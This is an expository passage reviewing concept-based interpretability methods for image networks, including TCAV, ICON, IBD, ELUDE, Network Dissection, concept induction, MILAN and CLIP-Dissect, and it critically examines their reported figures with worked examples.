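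Averaging has another drawback in transformers, the design behind most recent vision and language models. A transformer divides an image into patches and gives each patch its own list of activations. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) calculated the value along a concept's direction at every patch. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the patches showing the dog had high values for "animal" but also fairly high values for "person".

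Even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of the patches that belonged to a concept had values as high as the top 2 per cent of patches from images without it. However, most images that contained the concept had at least one such patch. Goldberg and colleagues therefore tried using only the strongest patch to decide whether a concept was present. Their results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which accepts images and text, are below. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls if a method misses the concept or reports it when it is absent.

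| Image collection | Average of all patches | Asking the model in words | Strongest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Detection worked best when only 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's own patches exceeded the threshold. Lower thresholds found more of the concept but produced too many false alarms. The threshold made little difference, however, for directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions without concept labels.

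Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention, the step in which patches exchange information. In a simplified model of an attention step that favours the concept, the gap Δ between two patches' values grows to

Δ′ = (1 + *λγV*) Δ

where *λ* and *γ* measure how strongly the step favours the concept and *V* measures how much the values vary. When a few patches have much higher values than the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest, so the strongest patches pull away from the others.

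This gives some support for using only a unit's strongest activations, as Network Dissection does, at least for detecting whether a concept is present. It doesn't show that the model's answers depend more on the patches with the strongest activations than on those with weaker ones.

### Disagreement between layers

A TCAV score describes one layer, and another layer may give a different answer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first to the activations in an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the second in a later one:

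*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

Here *f* is the part of the network between the two layers, and the equation has to hold for every image.

A ReLU is enough to break this rule. Suppose *v*₁ adds 1 to a unit just before a ReLU. For an image where the unit's value is 2, the output rises from 2 to 3, but for an image where the value is −3, the output stays at 0. No single *v*₂ can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth *f*, consistency is possible only if *f* is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly with each step along *v*₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form.

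They then measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50. The ordinary CAVs were more consistent than random ones. Adjusting the later CAV to fit the earlier one reduced the mismatch but couldn't eliminate it.

Sometimes the layers disagree enough to change the conclusion. In a network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" seemed to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. On ImageNet, stripes appeared to raise the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones. The classifiers for stripes were nevertheless more than 96 per cent accurate in every layer. The result for leopards is also suspicious because leopards have spots rather than stripes.

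To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues compared each TCAV score with the average score from CAVs for random images, and counted how many layers fell on the same side:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average) − 1|

A value of 1 means all the layers agree, 0.5 means they split three to one, and 0 means they split evenly. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But 23 per cent of the Elements values and 14 per cent of the ImageNet values were 0.5 or lower, so a user who tests only one layer risks being misled. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. This exposes disagreements but doesn't resolve them. In the melanoma network, for example, the scores for rulers pointed in opposite directions in two layers whose classifiers were almost equally accurate.

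### Correlated concepts

Concepts that often occur together tend to have similar CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues call this effect entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red, and the two CAVs were almost the same.

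Concepts that exclude each other often had a negative cosine similarity. The CAV for "red" therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green".

In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class's definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the network probably didn't use redness and that the score was misleading.

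That is plausible, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need redness. Every red shape in those pictures was a triangle, so the network could have given redness some weight as a clue. Showing the network striped red squares, which never occurred in training, would help settle the question. If they raised the score for "striped triangles" more than striped blue squares did, the network would be using the colour.

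*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes making the CAVs of different concepts orthogonal, that is, at right angles to each other, after the network has finished training. The textbook way to make a second direction orthogonal to a first is to subtract the part they share:

*v*₂′ = *v*₂ − (*v*₂ · *v*₁) *v*₁

If "triangle" is (1, 0) and "red" is (0.8, 0.6), the corrected direction for "red" is (0, 0.6), or (0, 1) after rescaling. Starting with "red" would instead leave "red" unchanged and alter "triangle", so the result of this simple method depends on the order. If two concepts always occur together, the subtraction leaves very little except noise. Some concepts, such as "dog" and "animal", should overlap.

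Soni and colleagues use a similar step, which Wenkmann and Garreau credit with making concept and non-concept images easier to separate. Easier separation is weak evidence of a better direction, since the classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space* that separated images better also gave directions further from the true direction.

### Testing all the concepts together

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that such repairs don't fix the underlying mistake of testing each concept separately. If a network that detects a brain disease relies on the patient's sex, and sex correlates with income in the test data, a separate test for income will also give a positive result.

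The ICON method divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts at once. It needs images labeled for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts.

1. Find a weighted combination of units and a weighted combination of concepts that vary together as much as possible. This technique is called partial least squares.
2. Remove what the pair explains and look for another, until a new pair adds less than 1 per cent.
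3. Within each pair, give the concept with the largest weight credit for everything it can explain. The next concept gets credit only for what is left, and so on.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs. The credits and the unexplained share sum to 1.

Suppose sex alone explains 40 per cent of the variance, income alone explains 15 per cent, and the two together explain 42 per cent. If sex has the larger weight, ICON assigns 40 per cent to sex and the remaining 2 per cent to income, with 58 per cent unexplained. Separate tests would report 40 per cent for sex and 15 per cent for income.

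Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated brain images, for which they could calculate the right answer. Of 100 possible concepts, 85 had no influence on the network. On an error scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, while the best competing methods scored 0.52 and 0.39. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of the irrelevant ones grew at least eightfold with ordinary linear classifiers and by at most a fifth with ICON.

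The researchers also added an artificial microscope lens to photographs of skin. One VGG-16 network was trained on images without the lens, so it couldn't have learned to associate the lens with melanoma. They tested it on images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1 per cent in the last two layers in every test. A linear classifier assigned it up to 12 per cent, and the CAV-based scores stayed high and drifted. Pattern-based CAVs had the same problem, so a more accurate direction doesn't prevent false alarms caused by correlations in the test images. In networks that had learned to use the lens, ICON's share for it rose to as much as 43 per cent.

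With real brain scans, the right answer was unknown. A network told binge drinkers from other people with 60.0 per cent accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's predictions mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This drop is good evidence for ICON's result, because the retraining didn't depend on ICON's assumptions.

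ICON gives shared variance to the strongest concept, which reduces false alarms but can also hide a concept that the network uses. If a network relied on both sex and income, ICON might assign most of the variance they share to sex. The same can happen when a concept correlates with the outcome. A sign that doctors use to diagnose melanoma will correlate with the diagnosis, so ICON could assign most of the shared variance to "melanoma" even if the network recognises the disease by that sign. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

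ICON also needs every concept labelled in the same images, whereas a CAV needs only one set of examples per concept. In the simulations, about 250 images were enough. Like the methods it is meant to replace, ICON can't find a concept that nobody has supplied, though it shows how much remains unexplained. For a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, age itself explained about 77 per cent of the variance in the predictions, and 30 other concepts together explained very little. The remaining 22 per cent or so could come from concepts missing from the list or from listed concepts that the network represents nonlinearly, and ICON can't yet distinguish between these two possibilities.

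## How much of a network the labelled concepts leave out

ICON left about 22 per cent of one brain-scan network's predictions unexplained. Two older methods, Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) and ELUDE, measure how much labelled concepts leave unexplained in scene classifiers. IBD divides the evidence for each class among labelled concepts and reports what is left over. ELUDE tries to reproduce a network's predictions from concept labels alone, then adds unnamed features until the match is nearly as close as possible.

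### Splitting a class into concepts and a residual

A ResNet averages each activation map in its last convolutional layer and computes the score for class *k* from the list of averages, *a*:

score = *w*ₖ · *a* + *b*ₖ

The weights *w*ₖ form a direction in activation space, so one can try to build that direction out of concept directions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write it as

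*w*ₖ = *s*₁*q*₁ + *s*₂*q*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*q*ₙ + *r*

Each *q* is the direction for a labelled concept, rescaled to length 1, and each *s* is the weight of that concept. The residual, *r*, is the part of the class direction that the concepts can't reproduce.

Like CAVs, the concept directions come from linear classifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each of 660 objects and parts in Broden, to recognise whether the concept appears at a given position in the activation map. For each class, a program adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the shortest residual. The weights must be positive, because people find the presence of a concept easier to understand as evidence than its absence.

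Multiplying every term by *a* splits the score of a single image in the same way. For one photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" supplied 21.0 per cent of the score, "palm" 7.6 per cent, "tail" 6.6 per cent and four other concepts 18.9 per cent, leaving a residual of 46.0 per cent. "Tail" may appear because gardeners often clip topiary into animals. For a living room, the largest contributions came from "wall", "sofa" and "table", and the residual was 40.2 per cent.

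The mean residual for a ResNet-50 trained on Places was 65.9 per cent. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the 660 concepts. That may be right, but the percentage depends on how one measures the residual. Suppose the class direction is (3, 4) and the only available concept direction is (1, 0). The best weight is 3, which leaves a residual of (0, 4). The residual has 80 per cent of the class direction's length but 64 per cent of its squared length. For an image with activations of 2 and 1, the residual contributes 4 of the 10 points in the score, or 40 per cent.

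Zhou and colleagues describe their figure only as the magnitude of the residual. If it is a ratio of lengths, the concepts account for 57 per cent of the squared length, and one could equally say that they explain more than half of the network.

A small residual wouldn't be conclusive either. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, and 660 directions in a 512-dimensional space, even meaningless ones, can generally be combined to give any class direction exactly. The residual is informative only because IBD uses few concepts and no negative weights.

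People can also be satisfied with an explanation that leaves a lot out. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk generally found IBD's explanations more reasonable than Network Dissection's or ordinary heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. But the raters saw at most four heatmaps per explanation, so they were judging the named concepts, not how much those concepts left out.

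### Predicting the network's answers from labels

IBD finds its concept directions in the network's own activations, so the direction for "sofa" may include whatever usually accompanies sofas. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, start with labels that people gave the images:

1. Record which listed concepts each image contains, as a string of ones and zeros, and which class the network predicts.
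2. Train a linear classifier to predict the network's answer from the ones and zeros alone. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short.
3. Keep those weights fixed and add a few directions from the network's last layer of features, chosen to reproduce as many of the remaining answers as possible.

The order matters. If the program fitted everything together, it could simply copy the network's final layer and ignore the labels.

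Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on Places, with 19,733 labelled images from ADE. Their list had 112 concepts, all the objects and parts that appeared in at least 150 of the images used for fitting. They first asked only whether the network placed an image indoors or outdoors, and the classifier needed just six concepts:

| Concept | Counts towards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
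| Sky | outdoor | 2.14 |
| Tree | outdoor | 1.44 |
| Building | outdoor | 0.87 |
| Floor | indoor | 1.59 |
| Wall | indoor | 1.32 |
| Ceiling | indoor | 0.61 |

In a room with a view of the sky, the sky adds 2.14 towards "outdoor", but the floor, wall and ceiling together add 3.52 towards "indoor", so the classifier predicts "indoor", ignoring a constant term. Using six labels, the classifier reproduced 95.7 per cent of the network's answers.

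Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all the network's features, using the same ADE images, to find the highest figure one could expect. It was 97.7 per cent. The classifier couldn't match every answer because the network had learned from different photographs.

The labels did much worse when the question was which of 16 groups of scenes an image belonged to:

| Network's decision | Concepts used | Answers reproduced from labels | With unnamed directions added | Ceiling |
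|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 6 | 95.7% | – | 97.7% |
| 16 scene groups | 29 | 46.2% | over 75% (8 directions) | 78.0% |

The labels reach 98 per cent of the ceiling for the first decision and 59 per cent for the second. Both cases use the same network design and list of concepts, so it makes little sense to ask what share of a network a concept list explains without specifying the decision.

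The results also varied widely around the average of 46.2 per cent. The labels recovered 99.0 per cent of the network's "home or hotel" answers and 93.5 per cent of those for commercial buildings and towns, but only 12.4 per cent for shopping and dining. For seven of the 16 groups, including indoor sports and industrial sites, they recovered none. ADE has many pictures of homes, which gave the classifier more examples to learn from and raised the average. The figure might be quite different with a more balanced collection.

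Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same 660 concepts as IBD for all 365 scenes. Of the 121 scenes that the network predicted more than 25 times on ADE, the labels-only classifier never predicted 46, including "arcade" and "berth". It recovered more than 80 per cent of the network's answers for only eight scenes, such as bedrooms, kitchens and highways. With 32 unnamed directions, the explanation reproduced over 65 per cent of the network's answers, and with 64 it reproduced over 70 per cent. In their later comparison of probe datasets, a retrained final layer matched 75.7 per cent of a similar network's answers on ADE, so 70 per cent is probably close to the maximum.

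### The remainder is more than missing concepts

The gap between 46.2 and 78.0 per cent may include decisions that depend on listed concepts as well as missing ones, because the labels only record whether something is present. A network can also use the size of a bed, the number of chairs or the position of a sink, and ELUDE would count all of this as part of the remainder even though "bed", "chair" and "sink" are on the list.

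An experiment on bird classification suggests that this effect is large. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a concept bottleneck model, a network designed to predict labelled attributes first and then identify the species from those predictions. This one used 112 attributes, such as throat colour and bill shape. Although the model was designed to use these attributes, their true labels reproduced only 29.4 per cent of its answers. For an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same birds, the figure was 26.6 per cent.

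The likely reason is that the model predicts a continuous value for each attribute rather than a one or a zero. Rounding these values lowers its accuracy considerably, so the exact values evidently carry information about the species beyond the named attribute. Having only about 17 images per species to fit the explanation probably contributed too. In any case, a network can have a large remainder even when its designers have built the concept list into it.

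The labelled concepts still reduce the number of directions needed to mimic the network. For the 16 scene groups, an explanation without labels needed 32 directions, while one with 29 labelled concepts needed only about eight. Similarly, eight added directions were enough to reproduce over 80 per cent of the bottleneck model's answers, compared with 32 for the ordinary ResNet-18.

### What the unnamed directions turned out to show

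Ramaswamy and colleagues tried to work out what the added directions represented by looking at the images with the highest and lowest values along each one. With only one or two directions, they saw no clear theme, presumably because each combined several things. With four, images of castle-like buildings had the highest values along one direction, and images of people eating had the lowest along another. With eight, they could recognise shop windows and golf courses, and they also mention bowling alleys.

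It would be easy to add "shop window" to the list and run the program again, which would leave fewer directions unnamed. The unnamed directions are therefore partly a list of suggestions for new concepts, though somebody has to look at the pictures and name the concepts, as in the hand-labelling studies before 2017.

Some of these discoveries are less informative than they seem, because bowling alleys, castles and golf courses are themselves scene categories in Places. A direction for bowling alleys shows that the network can tell them from other places, which it was trained to do, but not whether it uses the lanes, the pins or the lighting. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that some directions pick out a subclass. In the bottleneck model, one direction had its highest values for the roadrunner and its lowest for the scissor-tailed flycatcher, and another had its lowest for the rock wren.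 The labels alone had never predicted any of these three species.

Heatmaps showed that the unnamed part of the explanation often depended on the edges of the image instead of the main object in the middle. Its heatmaps overlapped less with the outlines of labelled objects than the network's own heatmaps did (an average IoU of 6.5 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent). They overlapped more than the network's for only a few concepts, mostly backgrounds such as walls and sky. The network seems to use the surroundings of objects in ways that labels for the objects don't capture.

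### How many units get a label

ELUDE and IBD measure the part of a network's decisions that the labelled concepts don't explain. One can also count the units that match no concept, or the concepts that match no unit, and published figures for these are easy to confuse.

Ramaswamy and colleagues state in a footnote that Network Dissection explains 52.9 per cent of a network's units and IBD 65.9 per cent. The IBD figure is a mistake, because it is the mean residual, the part that IBD did not explain, and it describes class directions, not units. The 52.9 per cent figure doesn't appear in the text of Bau and colleagues' original paper or Zhou and colleagues' longer version. It could come from one of their charts, but the footnote doesn't name the network or the layer.

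Freiesleben thinks the concepts cover much less of a network. Even in a ResNet, he writes, only a small fraction of units have an IoU above 0.04 with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. He doesn't give the totals either, but the second claim implies a minimum for the first. If the quarter refers to all 1,197 concepts in Broden, about 299 have a match. Each needs at least one unit, and "airplane" alone has 37, so at least 335 units must pass the threshold. That is at least 16 per cent of a last layer of 2,048 units, which some readers may not consider a small fraction.

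Counts with known totals give a clearer picture:

| Network and layer | What was counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth layer | Units that are object detectors | 81 of 256 | 32% |
| AlexNet, fifth layer | Units with a program label that people accepted | about 138 of 256 | 54% |
| AlexNet, fifth layer | Units for which people had no valid description | 62 of 256 | 24% |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | Concepts matched by at least one unit | 93 of 1,825 | 5% |

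The first two rows differ partly because one counts a unit as a detector only if its IoU exceeds 0.04, while for the other, raters judged each unit's best label whatever its score. The AlexNets were also trained on different versions of Places. So it is reasonable to say that between a third and a half of the units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet get a usable label. There is no reason to expect the same share in other networks or earlier layers.

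The share of matched concepts depends heavily on what is in the list. The figures that Bau and colleagues give for VGG-16 can be divided by category:

| Category | Concepts on the list | Concepts matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Materials | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Objects | 335 | 51 | 15% |
| Parts | 1,452 | 22 | 2% |

Counting the 1,340 halves of objects as parts lowers the overall share to 5 per cent. Without them, it could be as high as 19 per cent. A layer's width also limits how many concepts it can match, because each unit gets only one label. An AlexNet layer with 256 units can match at most 21 per cent of the concepts in Broden.

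The share of matched concepts is also a poor measure of how much the network has learned, because combinations of units may represent some of the unmatched concepts.

### Features that people found by looking

Researchers discovered the function of some units in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) by inspection, including the high-low frequency detectors and the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe in *Zoom In*. Each curve detector responds to a curved edge at a particular angle, and together a family of them covers all angles. Two tests give far stronger evidence that these units detect curves than a row of similar pictures would. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one unit, its response weakened and the unit for the next angle responded instead. They also wrote weights by hand that detected curves in much the same way.

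Broden has no label for a curved edge. A unit that detects curves may follow the rim of a plate, but it overlaps only slightly with the label "plate" because Broden outlines whole objects. The unit also responds to wheels and arches. Its best match might be a texture such as "spiralled", which would be misleading. Anyone could have put a concept as ordinary as a curve on the list, but the people who compiled Broden used collections made for other purposes, and nobody had needed to outline curves in photographs.

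Finds like the "vertical rails" unit in a scene classifier show that a list of over a thousand concepts can miss features with simple descriptions. We can't tell from them how common such features are, because researchers report only the units they managed to understand. The 62 AlexNet units without a valid human description may include features that are as consistent as curves but that nobody recognised in the pictures.

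### Three explanations for a low score

A unit that matches nothing on the list may respond to nothing in particular, to a mixture of unrelated things, or to a single concept that the list lacks. An example shows why the IoU can't separate these cases. As in the earlier calculation with lamps, the images contain 50 million pixels, and each unit is active on 250,000 of them. Every unit below has 62,500 active pixels on its best-matching concept:

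| What the unit responds to | Best match | Pixels with that label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated objects, equally | one of the four | 1,500,000 | 0.037 |
| Vertical rails, a quarter of them on fences | fence | 1,500,000 | 0.037 |
| Blurred edges, spread evenly over the images | sky | 12,500,000 | 0.005 |
| Nothing in particular | sky | 12,500,000 | 0.005 |

None of the four units counts as a detector. A score of 0.037 is well above chance, so noise is an unlikely explanation, but the unit could be responding to a mixture of concepts or to a concept missing from the list. A score of 0.005 is what chance would produce, but a unit with a perfectly consistent function can score just as low if its feature is unrelated to any labelled object.

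The concept may be on the list but fail to match because it covers too many or too few pixels, or because it rarely appears in the probe images. The second problem probably affected some of the units that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled using two datasets.

Other tests can narrow down the possibilities. Ablation can rule out noise, and checking which earlier units drive a unit's responses can reveal a mixture. A missing concept is the hardest to confirm, because someone has to guess what the concept is and then find or make images to test the guess.

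An unmatched unit can still matter to a network's decisions, as the ablation results for VGG-16 suggested. For example, it could be the only unit that detects a hospital's logo in the corner of its X-rays.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training images but has no real connection with it. They then tested whether explanation methods revealed the cue to someone who wasn't looking for it. Kim, who led the work on TCAV, was one of the researchers.

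The images were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The hand X-rays showed bones at different stages of development, and the network had to estimate the patient's age group. In one version of the training data, every X-ray of a child before puberty had a small tag with the name of a hospital. Other versions used vertical stripes or a blurred background as the cue instead. Only one class had the cue, so the network could recognise that class without using the bones.

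To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers took images without it that the network assigned to other classes. They added the cue and calculated

spurious score = (images that switched to the cue's class) / (all images tested)

If the tag moved 900 of 1,000 X-rays into the youngest group, the score would be 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious. For comparison, the researchers trained normal networks that scored below 0.1 for all three cues.

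They then calculated TCAV scores for clinical concepts and for the cues. When they tested the cues themselves, TCAV showed that the networks relied on the tag and the stripes, but it was less reliable for the blur, perhaps because a blurred background is a less distinctive pattern. TCAV gave no false alarms for normal networks, whereas the saliency methods often highlighted a tag that the network did not use.

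To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the cue, Adebayo and colleagues left it out of the concepts they tested and compared only the scores for clinical concepts. They found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks for any of the three cues. This doesn't prove the scores were identical, but the result makes sense. On an X-ray without a tag, the network has to use the bones, so its scores for clinical concepts can look normal.

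A real user would have a harder task than the researchers in this test, who could compare each spurious network with a normal one. A hospital, for example, usually has only the network it wants to check.

They also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at explanations of a network that classified dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some knew about the possible spurious cues and others didn't. The median ratings were:

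| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Spurious network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for participants without a warning. That slightly understates the effect of TCAV and saliency maps, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3 with both. The explanations may have made people hesitate, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily go ahead with a network its staff merely felt unsure about.

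*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to this line of work, proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues after all.

Measuring the remainder might also help, though Adebayo and colleagues did not test this. Suppose someone applied ELUDE to the hand X-rays with a list of clinical concepts. If some of the images had the tag, the network would put them in the youngest group whatever their bones looked like, and the clinical labels would fail to predict its answers, which would show that the list was missing something. If none of the images had the tag, the labels could predict the network's answers very well, and the small remainder would be falsely reassuring.

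## Inventories that do not start from a fixed list

TCAV can miss a network's dependence on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray if nobody thought to test the tag. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by making the list enormous, letting programs write labels in free text, and grouping a network's activations before anyone names them. In chess, they have also looked for concepts that people don't have. Each approach can find things that a search of Broden would miss, but people's words or labelled images still limit it at some point.

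### Two million candidate labels

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, took their candidate labels from a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, some 1,700 times as many as Broden has. They trained a ResNet to sort ADE photographs into ten kinds of scene and labelled 64 units near its output, in a layer where each unit produces a single number per image. Their method, concept induction, has five steps:

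1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network. For each unit, images that reach at least 80 per cent of its highest activation form a positive set, and images that reach at most 20 per cent form a negative set.
2. Link each photograph to the hierarchy through the names of the objects that people have labelled in it. The names have to match exactly, so the label "door" links to the class "door".
3. Search for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive images but not the negative ones.
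4. Download images for this label from Google. If at least 80 per cent of them activate the unit at all, the label is confirmed.
5. Use images held back from step 4 to test whether the unit responds more strongly to its own label than to the labels of other units.

The second step reintroduces a fixed list, because only ADE's object labels link each photograph to the hierarchy. The search can therefore find those objects and the broader classes that contain them, but not the rest of the 2 million classes.

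The search ranks labels by their coverage, which is the share of images that a label sorts correctly:

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that don't) / all images in both sets

Coverage is a lenient score when most images are negative. With 20 positive and 600 negative images, a label that fits one positive image and nothing else has a coverage of 601/620, or 0.97. The later tests on new images are therefore much more informative.

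Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with GPT-4, which received the object labels as text, and with CLIP-Dissect, a method that needs no labelled images. These are the results for the 64 units:

| Method | Units whose label passed both tests | Different labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |

The paper emphasises the number of different labels each method produced, and concept induction produced the most. GPT-4 found valid labels for more units than concept induction did, but many of its labels were repeated.

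A label can pass both tests even if the unit often responds to other things. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler measured how often this happens. The unit for "buffet" exceeded a fifth of its maximum activation in 12.4 per cent of images without a buffet. They take this to mean that the unit is wrong in at most 12.4 per cent of the cases where it is this active, but that error rate also depends on how common buffets are. If one image in 100 shows a buffet, and the unit is this active for all of those, there are about 12 false alarms for every correct detection, so the unit is wrong in about 92 per cent of these cases.

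Using several units together reduces false alarms. One skyscraper unit was active in 51.6 per cent of images without skyscrapers, while all four units in a group were active together in 13.1 per cent. The group still responded to 80.6 per cent of the skyscrapers.

The method has also worked on other networks. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler, in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, validated 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7 labels for networks trained on five sets of scenes, the last and largest of which had 50 categories. When they retrained the original network, the label for unit 22 changed from "skyscraper" to "bus". This concerned them, but the numbering of units is arbitrary, so there was no reason to expect the same label. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, validated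 labels for 29 of 64 units on another collection of scenes. Six of those units were labelled "snowy mountain", one of the ten classes the network had learned to recognise.

### Labels in free text

A program can also write a description of each unit instead of choosing one from a list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced such a method, called MILAN:

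1. Take the 15 images that activate a unit most and mark the regions where its activation is in the top 1 per cent.
2. Give the marked images to a captioning network, which proposes descriptions of what the regions have in common.
3. Choose the description *d* with the highest value of

   log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d* | *E*) is the estimated probability that a person would use the description *d* for these regions, *E*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use it whatever the unit. The second term favours specific descriptions over vague ones. Suppose the captioner gives "similar patterns" a probability of 0.02 for these regions and 0.01 in general, and gives "splashes of water" 0.01 and 0.00001. The scores are −3.0 and −2.3, so MILAN chooses "splashes of water" even though it is half as probable for these regions.

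MILAN can describe things that Broden has no label for, such as long, thin objects or the top boundaries of horizontal objects. On networks left out of the captioner's training, its descriptions agreed better with human ones than Network Dissection's did. On a measure of similarity in meaning, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, and Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25.

But the captioner learned from descriptions written by people. Hernandez and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the marked regions for about 20,000 units in seven networks and collected three descriptions of each. MILAN can be badly wrong on inputs unlike these examples. It labeled one unit that responds to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes", and a unit for crowds as "athletes".

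The descriptions can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs, half of which had the name of the correct class written in a corner, and tested it on photographs with random names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Switching off 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8 per cent, while switching off units chosen without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. TheyGused the test images to decide how many units to switch off. When they made that decision without the test images, the gain was 3.1 points.

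Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided collecting descriptions by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and the vectors are similar if the text describes the image. Their method has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well every word on a list fits every image in a collection. The images need no labels.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record each unit's average activation.
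3. Give the unit the word that fits its most strongly activating images best, after correcting for words that fit most units.

This takes less than four minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. Extending the list is easy too, since a new concept requires only a word. CLIP-Dissect still needs a list, however, and Oikarinen and Weng showed how much depends on it. They labelled the output units of a ResNet-50, where the right answer is the name of the class, and measured how similar the labels were to those names:

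| Word list | Average similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The network, the images and CLIP were the same each time. A list of only 1,000 words gave by far the best labels because it contained the right answers, but nobody knows which 1,000 words to use for a unit in the middle of a network. Oikarinen and Weng also warn that the method may fail on specialised images, such as astronomical ones, that CLIP handles poorly.

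### How accurate free-text labels are

A free-text label is hard to check because there may be no collection of images that show what it describes. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) solves this by giving the label to a text-to-image model. It then runs the generated images and a set of ordinary photographs through the network and compares the unit's activations on the two sets. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph does. A label unrelated to the unit should score about 0.5.

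They tested labels for 50 units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Besides MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, they included INVERT, which chooses from the labels of an existing dataset.

| Method | AUC, lowest to highest network average |
|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44–0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78–0.95 |
| INVERT | 0.73–0.96 |

INVERT has an advantage here because it selects labels for their AUC. Descriptions like "similar patterns" hurt MILAN's score because an image generator can hardly draw them, but they are also too vague to help a reader much. In a ResNet-18, labels generally scored lower in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words.

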